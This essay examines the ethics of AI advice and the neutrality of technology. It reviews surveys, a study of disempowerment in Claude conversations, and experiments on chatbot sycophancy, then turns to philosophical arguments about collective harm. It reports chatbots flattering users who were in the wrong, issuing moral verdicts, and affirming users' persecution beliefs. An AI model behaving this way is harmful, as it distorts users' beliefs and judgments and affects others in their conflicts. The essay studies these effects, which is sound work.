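Asking AI for advice is now common among young people. Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and a third had used it as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). In the United States, Canada and Britain, 20 percent of young people used AI every day for any purpose, while almost 40 percent did in Brazil.

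YouthLink Scotland's *Generation Isolation 2025* reports that 39 percent of 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England had turned to chatbots for advice, company or support, though only 6 percent trusted AI more than a real person. Among American adults who use the internet, 27 percent had significant emotional or social dealings with AI, according to a May 2026 survey described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026).

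None of these figures measures how many people follow the advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only for cases where someone making an important decision adopts an AI's recommendation or framing with little checking, comparison or thought of their own. They concede that nobody knows how common this is, because most studies measure whether people use AI or are willing to, not what they then decide.

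They also describe how AI advice can improve poor decisions, suggest options people would not have considered, and help those who can't find or afford a professional. It may even make decisions more varied by giving people information they previously lacked. The same chatbot may supplement a lawyer for one person and replace a lawyer for another. We should therefore compare its influence with that of the advice each person would otherwise have had, if any.

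### A week of conversations with Claude

Anthropic has access to what people ask its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which people come to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that don't fit their own values, or act against those values. By values they mean deep guiding principles that apply across many situations, not passing preferences.

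Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort this person's beliefs by leading them to think the forest is only scrubland. It could distort their value judgment by pressing them, without their noticing, to put economic needs above the environment. Or it could distort their actions by drafting a public comment that doesn't express their view.

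Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. A small model first removed conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user meant harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, though this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

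| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Sharma and colleagues apply these rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, 76,000 conversations a day, or nearly 28 million a year, would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. The number of people would be smaller, since one person can have many such conversations, and other chatbots may have different rates.

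These severe cases do not represent ordinary operation well. In some of them, Claude assured users that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, which is plainly a failure. On the rating scale, mild potential for distorted value judgments includes an AI that may subtly influence users who remain in charge, but the rates in the table exclude mild cases.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common when people asked about their lives. It appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture. It appeared in less than 1 percent of conversations on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

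In the conversations with the most potential to distort value judgments, users typically asked Claude for a verdict and received one. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", declared who was in the right and told people to leave, and users seldom objected. The study is therefore better at detecting open moral verdicts than the kind of influence in the care home example. The model that rated the conversations was also closely related to the models that gave the advice, so it may have rated the same assumptions as neutral.

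The potential that Sharma and colleagues describe is not itself harm. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient's treatment, which can serve the patient well or badly. But the absence of detected cases doesn't prove that value judgments were safe. Finding none in 1.5 million conversations suggests that detectable cases are rarer than about two in a million. However, a case was detectable only if it left some mark in the same conversation, and people who regret a decision months later have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

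The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs also gave high ratings. Ratings were much lower when people had acted or judged against their own values, which is unsurprising because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed or the people who leave ratings had.

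Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what users had valued beforehand or whether they felt differently a month later. Logs also can't show what the same person would have decided after talking to a friend, or to a chatbot that answered differently; that comparison requires an experiment.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in 11 models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

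One person posted that they had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. In the most popular human reply, someone explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and added that people normally expect parks to provide bins. GPT-4o sided with the poster partly by treating bins as the norm, which put the park at fault.

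Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in the wrong in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. The second experiment also varied whether the reply supposedly came from an AI or a person. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got approval with those who got criticism.

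| Experiment | People | Willingness to repair the conflict | Belief that they were in the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | 28% lower | 62% higher |
| Imagined conflict, AI or human adviser | 801 | 21% lower | 43% higher |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 10% lower | 25% higher |

The measure of willingness to repair combined answers on whether people thought they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. In the live chat, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read approval. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the result.

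The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery. For the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Some of the difference may come from the second version making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The researchers left out a neutral version for comparison because people often took neutral replies as approval. This suggests that an assistant can encourage someone simply by not objecting.

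The researchers had also chosen ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live chat, and nobody heard the other person's side, so some participants may have been in the right. The result shows that the chatbot's attitude affected participants' judgment, but it doesn't show that flattery made their judgment worse.

People rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted it more, and many called it "objective" or "fair". Participants trusted the adviser less when it was labelled an AI than when it was labelled a person, but its approval influenced them just as much. This is consistent with the finding that AI labels don't reduce persuasion. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. This supports Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's concern about advice that people mistake for neutral information, although people who are easily influenced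 may also be more likely to call an adviser objective.

The researchers instructed the flattering chatbot to approve, but it did so about as often as leading commercial models do without such an instruction. Like the exaggeration in AI-written paragraphs, flattery can be an unintended result of training on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer and that developers use in training. They gave it up to 32 answers to each of 360 requests designed to bring out disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest made little difference to how often such replies appeared, so at least in this test, the training signal neither strongly rewarded the problem nor corrected it.

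### An answer, an attitude and a value

Suppose a man quarrels with his brother, talks to a flattering chatbot, and then says he owes no apology. This could mean any of three things.

| What changed | How it would show | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| His answer | He says something different straight after the conversation | Yes, in the sycophancy experiments |
| His attitude | Weeks later, without the chatbot, he still thinks his brother was at fault | Partly, for opinions and beliefs on particular subjects |
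| His values | He cares less about reconciliation in general, including in quarrels he never discussed with it | No |

A person who changes his answer right after talking to a chatbot may not give the same answer the next morning, because he may still have been angry or repeating the last argument he heard. Cheng and colleagues measured people's answers only right after a single reply or conversation, and asked mainly what they intended to do. They then rightly told participants in the live chat that the chatbot's opinion had been part of the experiment, so a later survey of the same people could not have measured how long the effect lasts without that disclosure.

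There is some evidence that AI can change attitudes. The autocomplete experiments shifted people's opinions, at least for a short time. Cheng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But whether a conspiracy exists is a question of fact, and a person can change their mind about it without changing what they care about.

Nobody has shown that chatbots cause a lasting change in values, and the study of Claude conversations would be unlikely to detect one even with perfect records. The study counts a value judgment as distorted when it conflicts with the person's own values. If a year of advice had changed those values, the person's new judgments would fit them and so would not count as distorted. The person would also have no reason to express regret. Such a change could be for better or worse.

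To look for such an effect, researchers could ask people to rank principles such as independence, loyalty and tradition, then randomly assign them one of two assistants that differ in the same way as the replies about the care home. After a year, and again some months after removing the assistants, they would present dilemmas that participants had never discussed with AI. If users of the first assistant gave more weight to independence in those dilemmas than users of the second, and the two groups had started out alike, the assistant would be the likely cause. The researchers would also need to record how often people followed the advice and whether they still asked anyone else for it.

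Deliberately trying to change people's values for a year raises an ethical problem. Researchers could reduce it by comparing assistants that people already use, if the assistants' advice differs enough. Following people for that long is feasible. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that tracked chatbot use among more than 2,000 people for 12 months and found that using chatbots did not make them less lonely. A similar study could add a questionnaire about values.

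## The cases compared: is operation alone an ethical matter?

The argument about ordinary operation needs examples of AI systems that matter ethically while working as designed. The seven cases fit that description unevenly.

| Case | Did anyone do wrong? | Did people notice? | What changed | Who could complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline booking screens | Yes, when owners favoured their own flights | Airlines did, passengers rarely | Which flights people booked, by an unknown amount | Rival airlines, and they did |
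| Social media feeds | Nobody has shown it | Users in one experiment did not spot the new ranking | Political attitudes, slightly, in some experiments | Users, about their own feed |
| Writing assistants | No; researchers added the slant as a test | Most writers denied any influence | Opinions on single issues, and how writers come across | Writers and readers, if they found out |
| Shared models | No | Not from any single text | Style, and the range of stories | Nobody in particular |
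| Hiring software | Applicants allege it in court | Applicants saw a rejection but not its cause | Who loses access to many jobs, mostly in theory | Rejected applicants, if the law protects their group |
| AI for doctors, students and programmers | No | Programmers partly; students overrated their learning | What people can do without AI, for worse or better | Learners and patients, if someone ran a test |
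| Chatbots as advisers | Rarely | Many users called flattering replies objective | Judgments about a quarrel, straight after the chat | Users, and the people they quarrelled with |

The airline case is the only one in which a regulator banned a practice as unfair, and the companies hurt by that practice had lawyers. This is probably no coincidence, since people tend to find wrongdoing where someone has the means to look for it. A lack of complaints about writing assistants is therefore weak evidence that they are harmless.

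The argument describes an influence that is large, lasting, unnoticed, and nobody's fault, but none of the cases has all four features. The Turkish school experiment, in which practice with an ordinary chatbot lowered test scores, comes closest, but it covered only four sessions at a single school.

### Good or bad, a reason to act, or a wrong

Calling something an ethical matter can mean that it is good or bad, that it gives someone a reason to act, or that it wrongs someone. These meanings are easy to confuse because they often apply together. Only the first two apply to a flu epidemic, which is bad and gives health authorities a reason to vaccinate people, although the virus wrongs nobody.

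The school experiment is similar. Low test scores are bad for students who practised in order to learn, and a teacher who knew about the scores would have a reason to choose the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Yet the chatbot only did what the students asked, so it is hard to say who wronged whom.

That could change without any change to the software. Suppose a teacher reads the results, could switch to the other chatbot at no cost, and does nothing. The teacher may then wrong the students through neglect, even though keeping the same chatbot was blameless before the results were published. But ordinary operation, by definition, excludes plainly wrongful acts, so the argument can't show that ordinary operation is plainly wrong. A closer look at a system may still uncover wrongs that nobody had recognised.

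Something can also be good or bad without giving anyone a reason to act. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* relies on the principle that if something is valuable in some respect, people have reasons to respond favourably to it. That response may be only an attitude, such as being glad. A reason to act also requires someone who can act, and it is not a duty if the drawbacks of acting outweigh it. Some effects of AI, such as the spread of the random seed 42 in machine learning code, are neither good nor bad.

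On the strong reading of the argument, somebody has a duty to examine a system's effects and answer for them. There must be weighty reasons for such a duty, but nobody needs to have done wrong. Drug companies have to test a new medicine before they sell it, and nobody takes this as an accusation. They have this duty while the medicine's effects are still unknown, and it applies equally to medicines that turn out to do much good.

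### Pitt's defence of neutrality

Someone who accepts the neutrality thesis may reply that only what people do with a system can be good or bad, so the system itself is not an ethical matter. Heyndels notes that explicit defences of the thesis are hard to find. The American philosopher Joseph Pitt gave one in 2014, starting from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". He wrote, "Technological artifacts do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values."

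Pitt takes a value to be someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves them to act. Bridges can't endorse anything, so on this view they have no values. Suppose a planner wants to keep poor people off a road and orders bridges too low for buses to pass under. On the engineer's drawing, a bridge's height is one number among many, like the depth of the roadbed. Pitt asks which of these numbers is the prejudice, and how anyone could tell. The finished bridge contains only materials such as brick and stone.

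Pitt adds that even if artefacts could contain values, the claim would be trivial. Many people make decisions about a product between the first idea and the final sale, and every decision involves values, so nobody could identify the one value that the product embodies. Pitt also suspects that people deny that artefacts are neutral in order to escape blame. If a car hits a child because its brakes fail, the fault lies with a driver who neglected the brakes or with whoever made or inspected them badly.

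Miller replies that a value can be present without being easy to find, and that some designs work partly because people overlook them. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down. Most passers-by may never wonder why the bars are there, but someone who does can find out. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if three conditions hold: a function involves the value, the artefact needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features.

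This test works best for deliberate designs. When a feed gives heavy weight to replies, another explanation is that the company wants to keep people active. The test would therefore miss many effects that matter in ordinary operation.

Miller also denies that embodied values are trivial, because artefacts can outlast the attitudes of the people who built them. New York's subway has many staircases and few lifts, and making it accessible to disabled people would mean re-digging much of it, whatever New Yorkers now think about disability. Software can last too. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal.

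Feeds and chatbots are different because companies change them often. Any lasting influence would have to come through what users do afterwards. On X, for example, people began following activists and could still see their posts with the ranking turned off.

### Bridges, tomatoes and ultrasound

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, describes the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Robert Moses, who built roads and parks in New York from the 1920s, put up some two hundred of them. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too little for buses, which were twelve feet tall. According to Winner, Moses built them low on purpose to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by bus, away from places such as Jones Beach.

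The story is disputed. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it "counterfactual" and traces it to two interviews in Robert Caro's biography of Moses. One was with an engineer who had worked for Moses, the other with a planner who spoke almost half a century after the event. Joerges also found that authors had altered the story in retelling it. In one German version, Moses is an architect and the parkways are the only roads to the beaches.

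The dispute has little bearing on whether ordinary operation is an ethical matter, because even if the story is true, it is about a man who deliberately used concrete to do wrong, much as airlines used a ranking to favour themselves.

Winner also gave examples of harm that nobody intended. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass. It saved growers $5 to $7 a ton but cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought the developers had plotted this.

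Another of Winner's examples is the buses, buildings and pavements that kept many disabled people out of public life. The cause was more often neglect than intention, yet Winner held that "justice requires a remedy". So an arrangement can be unjust even if no particular builder or bus company wronged anyone. If every employer uses the same rule, the people it excludes from work might have the same kind of complaint.

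It is less clear that the harvester itself contained a value. If small farms had shared machines through a cooperative, more of them might have survived. Winner accepts that a similar device in another setting could have had different political effects. He argues that only a few technologies require a particular political arrangement, such as the atom bomb, which he thinks needs a strict chain of command under any government. His comparison of technologies to laws is more useful. People have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. Later, equipment, investment and habit make the choice hard to reverse.

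The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek studies how technologies mediate between people and the world. His main example, which John Danaher explains in *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021), is prenatal ultrasound. A scan shows the fetus as separate from its mother and measures signs of possible illness, such as a fold at the back of the neck. Parents come to see the fetus as a possible patient and themselves as having to decide. The birth of a child with Down's syndrome used to be a matter of fate, but where abortion is available it becomes a choice, and so does refusing the scan.

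Nobody developed ultrasound to bring this about, and the scanner works properly. Verbeek thinks moral decisions take shape between people and the things they use, but he does not regard the scanner as a moral agent or think anyone should blame it. The example supports the claim that ordinary operation can change people's moral situation, but not the claim that people fail to notice, because parents know about the scan.

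AI may create new decisions in the same way. Once a system reliably helps doctors find more polyps, working without it becomes a choice that a doctor may have to justify. In Miller's sporting example, judges used to pick the winner of a sprint by eye, but the sport required photo-finish cameras soon after they became available.

### Values without a designer's intention

Some philosophers think an artefact's values depend on its design. On this view, a sea dyke embodies safety because engineers designed it to keep people safe and it does so. Michael Klenk objects that designers' intentions are often impossible to discover. He also objects that, on this view, two identical objects could embody different values just because their makers had different aims, and an object's value could never change when people found a new use for it.

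Klenk relies instead on affordances, the actions an object makes possible for particular people in particular conditions. A chair affords sitting, but perhaps not to a small child. An artefact embodies a value if it affords an ability that people have reason to welcome or to oppose. An assault rifle has negative value even while nobody is firing it, because it makes killing easy.

This account suits ordinary operation, since no one has to intend the value. But objects afford too many things. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer spends years killing a man with a spoon. A spoon therefore affords killing, but it would be absurd to judge it as harshly as a rifle. Klenk accepts that the account needs more work on this point.

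The difficulty is greater for a chatbot, which can help someone learn algebra, cheat on an algebra exam or write a love letter. Its possible uses support almost every value and its opposite. To judge a chatbot, we also need to know how easy it makes each use, and for whom. Students could learn from either chatbot in the Turkish school, but only one would give a tired student the answer.

### Does the argument need values in things?

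A defender of neutrality can reply that all these examples show effects on people, not values in the technologies themselves. The harvester put small growers out of business, and ultrasound gave parents a decision to make.

Brey's account of embedded values is open to this reply. Brey calls a consequence an embedded value if it recurs in all the central uses of an artefact and regularly promotes or harms a value. A petrol car, for example, burns fuel and pollutes the air whenever someone drives it, though not when it stands in a museum. He doesn't think this makes a computer system a moral agent or open to blame. Pitt could agree with nearly all of this and object only to the word "value".

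The argument about ordinary operation is compatible with this point. It concerns what AI does to people's values and abilities, and these effects can be good or bad wherever we locate the values, so the argument doesn't need the premise that no technology of scale is neutral. Pitt's position is quite demanding for AI companies, because it makes designers and manufacturers responsible for how their products function.

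But the argument would fail if design made no difference and everything depended on use. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, treat this as the real issue. They read the neutrality thesis as the claim that a design alone gives no reason to expect effects in line with a value. They think Pitt is almost alone in taking talk of values "in" technology literally. The Turkish experiment, where the chatbot's design affected the test results, is good evidence against the thesis as they read it.

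Miller thinks the dispute about embodied values still matters in practice, because engineers who believe technology is neutral leave moral questions to users. He quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks. This is a reason to worry about how people use the neutrality thesis, but it isn't evidence that the thesis is false. An engineer who agrees with Pitt can still ask what a product will do to people.

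### Roads, clocks and electric light

Roads influence where people live, clocks make hourly pay possible, and electric light changed when people sleep, but people rarely think about these effects. Danaher cites electric light as an example of what the philosopher Don Ihde called a background relation, in which a technology becomes part of the setting and people stop seeing it as separate from the world. Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, points out that even a mountain affects what climbers do. If unnoticed influence is enough to make something an ethical matter, nearly everything seems to qualify.

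This conclusion is reasonable for roads and lighting. Governments hold public inquiries before they build motorways, and where a council puts street lamps can affect who feels safe walking home. Winner wanted people to examine new highways as carefully as they examine new laws.

The objection does show that AI doesn't deserve special attention simply because it mediates. Even a newest-first feed isn't neutral, so we can only compare one arrangement with another. How much attention a system deserves depends on how many people it affects and how seriously, how hard the effects are to reverse, and whether anyone is already checking them. By these criteria, Meta's ranking deserves a great deal of attention despite the null results of the 2020 experiments, whereas a wristwatch deserves almost none. Those experiments are an example of the examination such a system should get.

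### A difference in kind or in degree

AI might still differ in kind from roads and clocks, possibly because it adapts, so two people who ask a chatbot about the same problem can get different answers. Swoboda and Lauwaert use a similar feature against Pitt, who connects values with decisions and so excludes bridges, which make none. An AI agent chooses between options in pursuit of a goal, so Pitt's reason doesn't exclude it. Swoboda and Lauwaert also cite tests in text-based games in which agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one.

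These tests show that moral standards built into a program can change what it does, but not that the program endorses them. Pitt could say that the values belong to the people who put them there. Human advisers also adapt to each person, but a popular chatbot is unusual because it does this while reaching as many people as a road network.

Opacity is also a matter of degree. Nobody can inspect a recruiter's brain, and a program is in one way easier to examine, because researchers can give it the same application a thousand times with a single detail changed. Shared errors also existed before AI, such as when a mistake in a textbook reached every class that used it.

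Central control comes closest to making AI different in kind from the earlier cases. A company can change overnight the advice that millions of people receive, without their seeing any sign of it. A road authority cannot move a motorway that quickly, and a parliament that changes the rules for everyone publishes the new law. But newspaper owners could already change their papers' political line in a day.

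According to Brey, artefacts have stronger built-in consequences the more they act on their own and the more fixed their setting is. Hiring software acts largely on its own, in one setting. A general chatbot also acts on its own, but people use it for almost anything, so its built-in consequences are harder to identify.

If the cases differ only in degree, existing standards remain relevant. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, warns that treating AI as new moral ground encourages developers to ignore rules a field has built up over decades. For example, companies have offered chatbots for mental health advice and then shared what users confided for targeted marketing, which a therapist may not do.

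### Judging values that have changed

Existing standards are harder to apply if AI changes them. Philosophers call this process techno-moral change, an idea Tsjalling Swierstra helped to develop. De Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, illustrate it with cigarettes. In the 1960s, a considerate host might offer one to a guest. Today the same offer may seem inconsiderate because people's idea of a healthy life has changed.

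They also distinguish hard impacts, such as more or fewer wrong diagnoses, from soft impacts, such as a change in what counts as good care. Soft impacts can distort the measurement of hard ones. If hospitals came to define a good colonoscopy by the kinds of polyp that AI marks well, AI would look successful partly because it had influenced the definition.

Danaher describes a dilemma with the same structure, from Olya Kudina and Verbeek. When a technology is new, people don't yet know its social effects. By the time they do, the technology may have changed the values they would use to judge those effects. Danaher is not sure that this has ever happened on a large scale. The internet made people care more about being connected, but they had always cared about this to some extent.

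Suppose a woman who once put family duty first comes to put her independence first after years of advice from a chatbot. The change is a loss by her old values but an improvement by her new ones.

Judging only by the old values would rule out moral progress, since every real change of values looks like a mistake by the old ones. Mussgnug recommends a milder conservatism, based on Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy. Established norms often contain the lessons of past failures, so breaking them should prompt scrutiny, but people may replace them if the new practice serves the purposes of the field better. This test works well in medicine, where most people agree that the purpose is health, but it is less helpful to the woman because she has changed her mind about what her life is for.

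Using only the new values has the opposite fault, because a system could then earn approval by producing people who approve of it. Philosophers discuss a similar problem with adaptive preferences, which people adjust to fit the options they have. Jon Elster's example is the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Sen argued that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to want little, so their contentment is a bad measure of how well they live.

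Someone who can no longer write without a chatbot might likewise decide that writing alone was never worth the trouble. But satisfaction isn't always sour grapes. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy chatbot users were content with essays they found less creative. They could still have written alone, and some may have cared more about finishing.

A third approach is to look for what the two sets of values share. The cigarette example is easier than it first appears because hosts in both periods want to be kind to their guests. They disagree about what kindness requires, and evidence about smoking helps settle that disagreement.

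Where too little is shared, we can ask how the change came about. It is less suspect if the person knew about the influence, heard the case for the other side and could still choose differently. The woman could read both replies about the care home and see whether she still thinks the same. The test isn't neutral, since it assumes informed choice is valuable, and someone who puts tradition first may disagree. It is also fallible, because the Facebook users who came to accept the filtering of their feeds may have approved of it or only got used to it.

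For chatbots, this may not be a problem yet. But researchers who want to make a comparison later will need a record of what people valued before the change, and they can only collect it in advance.

### When the matter is a benefit

Most writing on whether technology is neutral focuses on harm. Swoboda and Lauwaert point out that when people say an AI system is not neutral, they usually mean it is sexist or racist, and seldom ask whether a system could embody a good value.

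Ordinary operation can also matter ethically because it does good. Its benefits give people reasons to act, for instance to make sure blind people can still afford a phone app that reads letters aloud, or to offer successful teaching tools at more universities.

People can overlook a benefit as easily as a harm. Patients who go home with an undetected adenoma don't know that an AI system might have found it, so they have no reason to complain that their hospital never bought such a system.

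## Who is responsible for small effects on very many people?

If a company gives millions of people slightly worse advice, each of them may have little to complain about. Philosophers have long argued over a related problem, in which many people each do something whose effect is too small for anyone to notice. The standard example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

### The harmless torturers

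In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

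Parfit concludes that each torturer acts just as wrongly under the new method, and offers two explanations. Each torturer may add a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand victims, which adds up to a great deal of pain. Or each may act wrongly as a member of a group that together causes great suffering. Parfit believes that people can suffer slightly more without being able to tell, but he prefers the second explanation because it doesn't depend on that belief.

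The appeal to a group fails when someone acts alone. Suppose there is only one torturer, and his victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He turns each switch once, and no victim feels a difference. Parfit was inclined to think that this torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed. Four years later, in a rough draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups altogether. He now thought it was enough to ask what effects each person could expect their own act to have.

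The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends this simpler approach in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He describes a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, an average of one chicken per purchase.

The torturers look different because no turn of the switch seems to trigger anything, but Kagan argues that some turn must. A victim asked "Are you in pain?" at every setting from 0 to 1,000 would answer no at 0 and yes at 1,000. If every setting felt the same as the one before it, the answer could never change. So at least one step must feel different, and each torturer risks being the one who causes it. The victim may not notice the difference when comparing two neighbouring settings. It might appear only in how often the victim reports mild discomfort, perhaps 11 times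 in a hundred instead of 10.

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, objects that an answer can change without any one torturer changing it. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a critical blog post, quotes her example of a machine that registers only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Near one kilovolt the reading could jump at any moment, probably because of some mechanical or environmental factor rather than the last billionth of a volt. Nefsky writes in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that in some cases of collective harm a person's act has no chance of making a difference, and that in others the chance is practically nil.

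The blog post replies that if we hold the other factors fixed, the reading still changes at some exact voltage, so some increase was necessary, even if it wasn't the last. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case, as Kagan thought, but that the victim may be unable to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing that threshold may do no morally relevant harm.

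Much of this dispute is about experiences such as pain. Parfit sets aside a less controversial case, in which a dose of radiation gives someone cancer many years later. The victim notices the cancer but not its cause. Unnoticed influence from AI is often closer to the radiation case than to the pain cases. A man who never makes up with his brother knows that they aren't speaking, but may not know that a chatbot's approval played a part. We can count the estrangement as a loss without deciding whether there are pains nobody can feel.

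### One developer and millions of users

A single developer is in one respect an easier case than a thousand torturers, each of whom can say that the victims would have felt just as bad without him. A company with 100 million users can't say this about its design, because changing the design changes the whole effect. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann, 2014) makes a similar point about carbon emissions. One short drive may not noticeably harm anyone, but a person's emissions over a year can, so we should judge the whole pattern. The problem is much harder when each contribution comes from a different person, but a chatbot's answers all come from one company, so we can judge them as a pattern too.

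In another respect, the developer is a harder case, because the torturers' victims end up in severe pain, whereas each user may lose very little even when we count everything the company does. Suppose an update wastes two seconds of each user's time. Over 100 million users that comes to more than six years, but few people would think it as bad as locking someone up for six years. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* considers how serious such scattered harms can be, and suggests that someone about to inflict a tiny harm on each of many people could, in some cases, be liable to be killed to defend those people.

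Now suppose the update instead leads one user in 100,000 to break off contact with a brother or sister for good. That is 1,000 people who each lose something serious, though nobody can say who they are. We can object to the update because of these losses, without adding up trivial harms. Parfit shows why tiny risks matter when there are many of them, using the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If a reactor has many parts, and each has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any day, there will soon be a catastrophe. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) calls this mistake rounding to zero. The same small average effect can be a trivial change for everybody or a large one for a few people, so a developer needs to know which it is.

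Developers do not have complete control either. A company with a fifth of the market can say, as a torturer might, that its competitors would give much the same advice. Some effects also have too many sources to trace. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of falling trust in online sources, for which it may be difficult to hold any one company strictly liable. Control is also divided within a company, where one team chooses the training data and another sets the ranking weights. But the company decides whether to release the product and can change it afterwards, which a thousand strangers could not do so easily.

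The torturers also know what they are doing, while a developer may not. In the 1988 draft, Parfit distinguishes what someone ought to do on the evidence from what they would do if they knew all the facts. In his example, water is rising and ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, equally likely to be in either. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. On this evidence, the rescuers should close the third gate, even though they know that closing one of the other two would save all ten.

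A developer that can't tell which way its chatbot leans might similarly prefer a design that limits the damage in either direction. The example also shows the value of information, since the rescuers would save the tenth man if they could find out where the men were. A company with records of millions of conversations can often check which way its chatbot leans, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for the company than for its users.

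### A duty to people who chose the product

Unlike the victims of torture, most people who use a chatbot chose to use it and find it useful. Small benefits to many people also add up. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, but together the pints relieve severe thirst. A developer can likewise claim credit for small benefits to many users. Anyone who thinks the developer has special duties to its users must explain why it has them even though the users chose the chatbot and benefit from it.

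Robert Goodin's principle that we should protect people who are vulnerable to our actions largely holds even when they choose the relationship and benefit from it, as patients do with their doctors. Goodin thought that duties of this kind come from the dependence itself, not just from a promise or a contract. Vulnerability varies with what is at stake and what alternatives someone has. A person who consults only a chatbot about leaving a marriage is much more vulnerable than one who asks it to recommend a film. Being able to switch to another product reduces vulnerability, but only for users who suspect they have a reason to switch.

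The principle also protects people who never chose the product, such as a brother the user is quarreling with. The user's benefits give him no reason to accept a worse outcome for himself. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) likewise holds that developers have moral duties to everyone their products affect, not only to users.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers an objection that applies even if no one loses out. He understands freedom as not living under another's unchecked power. The slave of a kind master may never be interfered with but is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, a company's power to bias the advice that millions of people receive is objectionable even if the company never uses it. Agreeing to the terms of service doesn't remove the objection, because Pettit thinks people need a lasting ability to contest power,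 and consenting at the start doesn't give them that.

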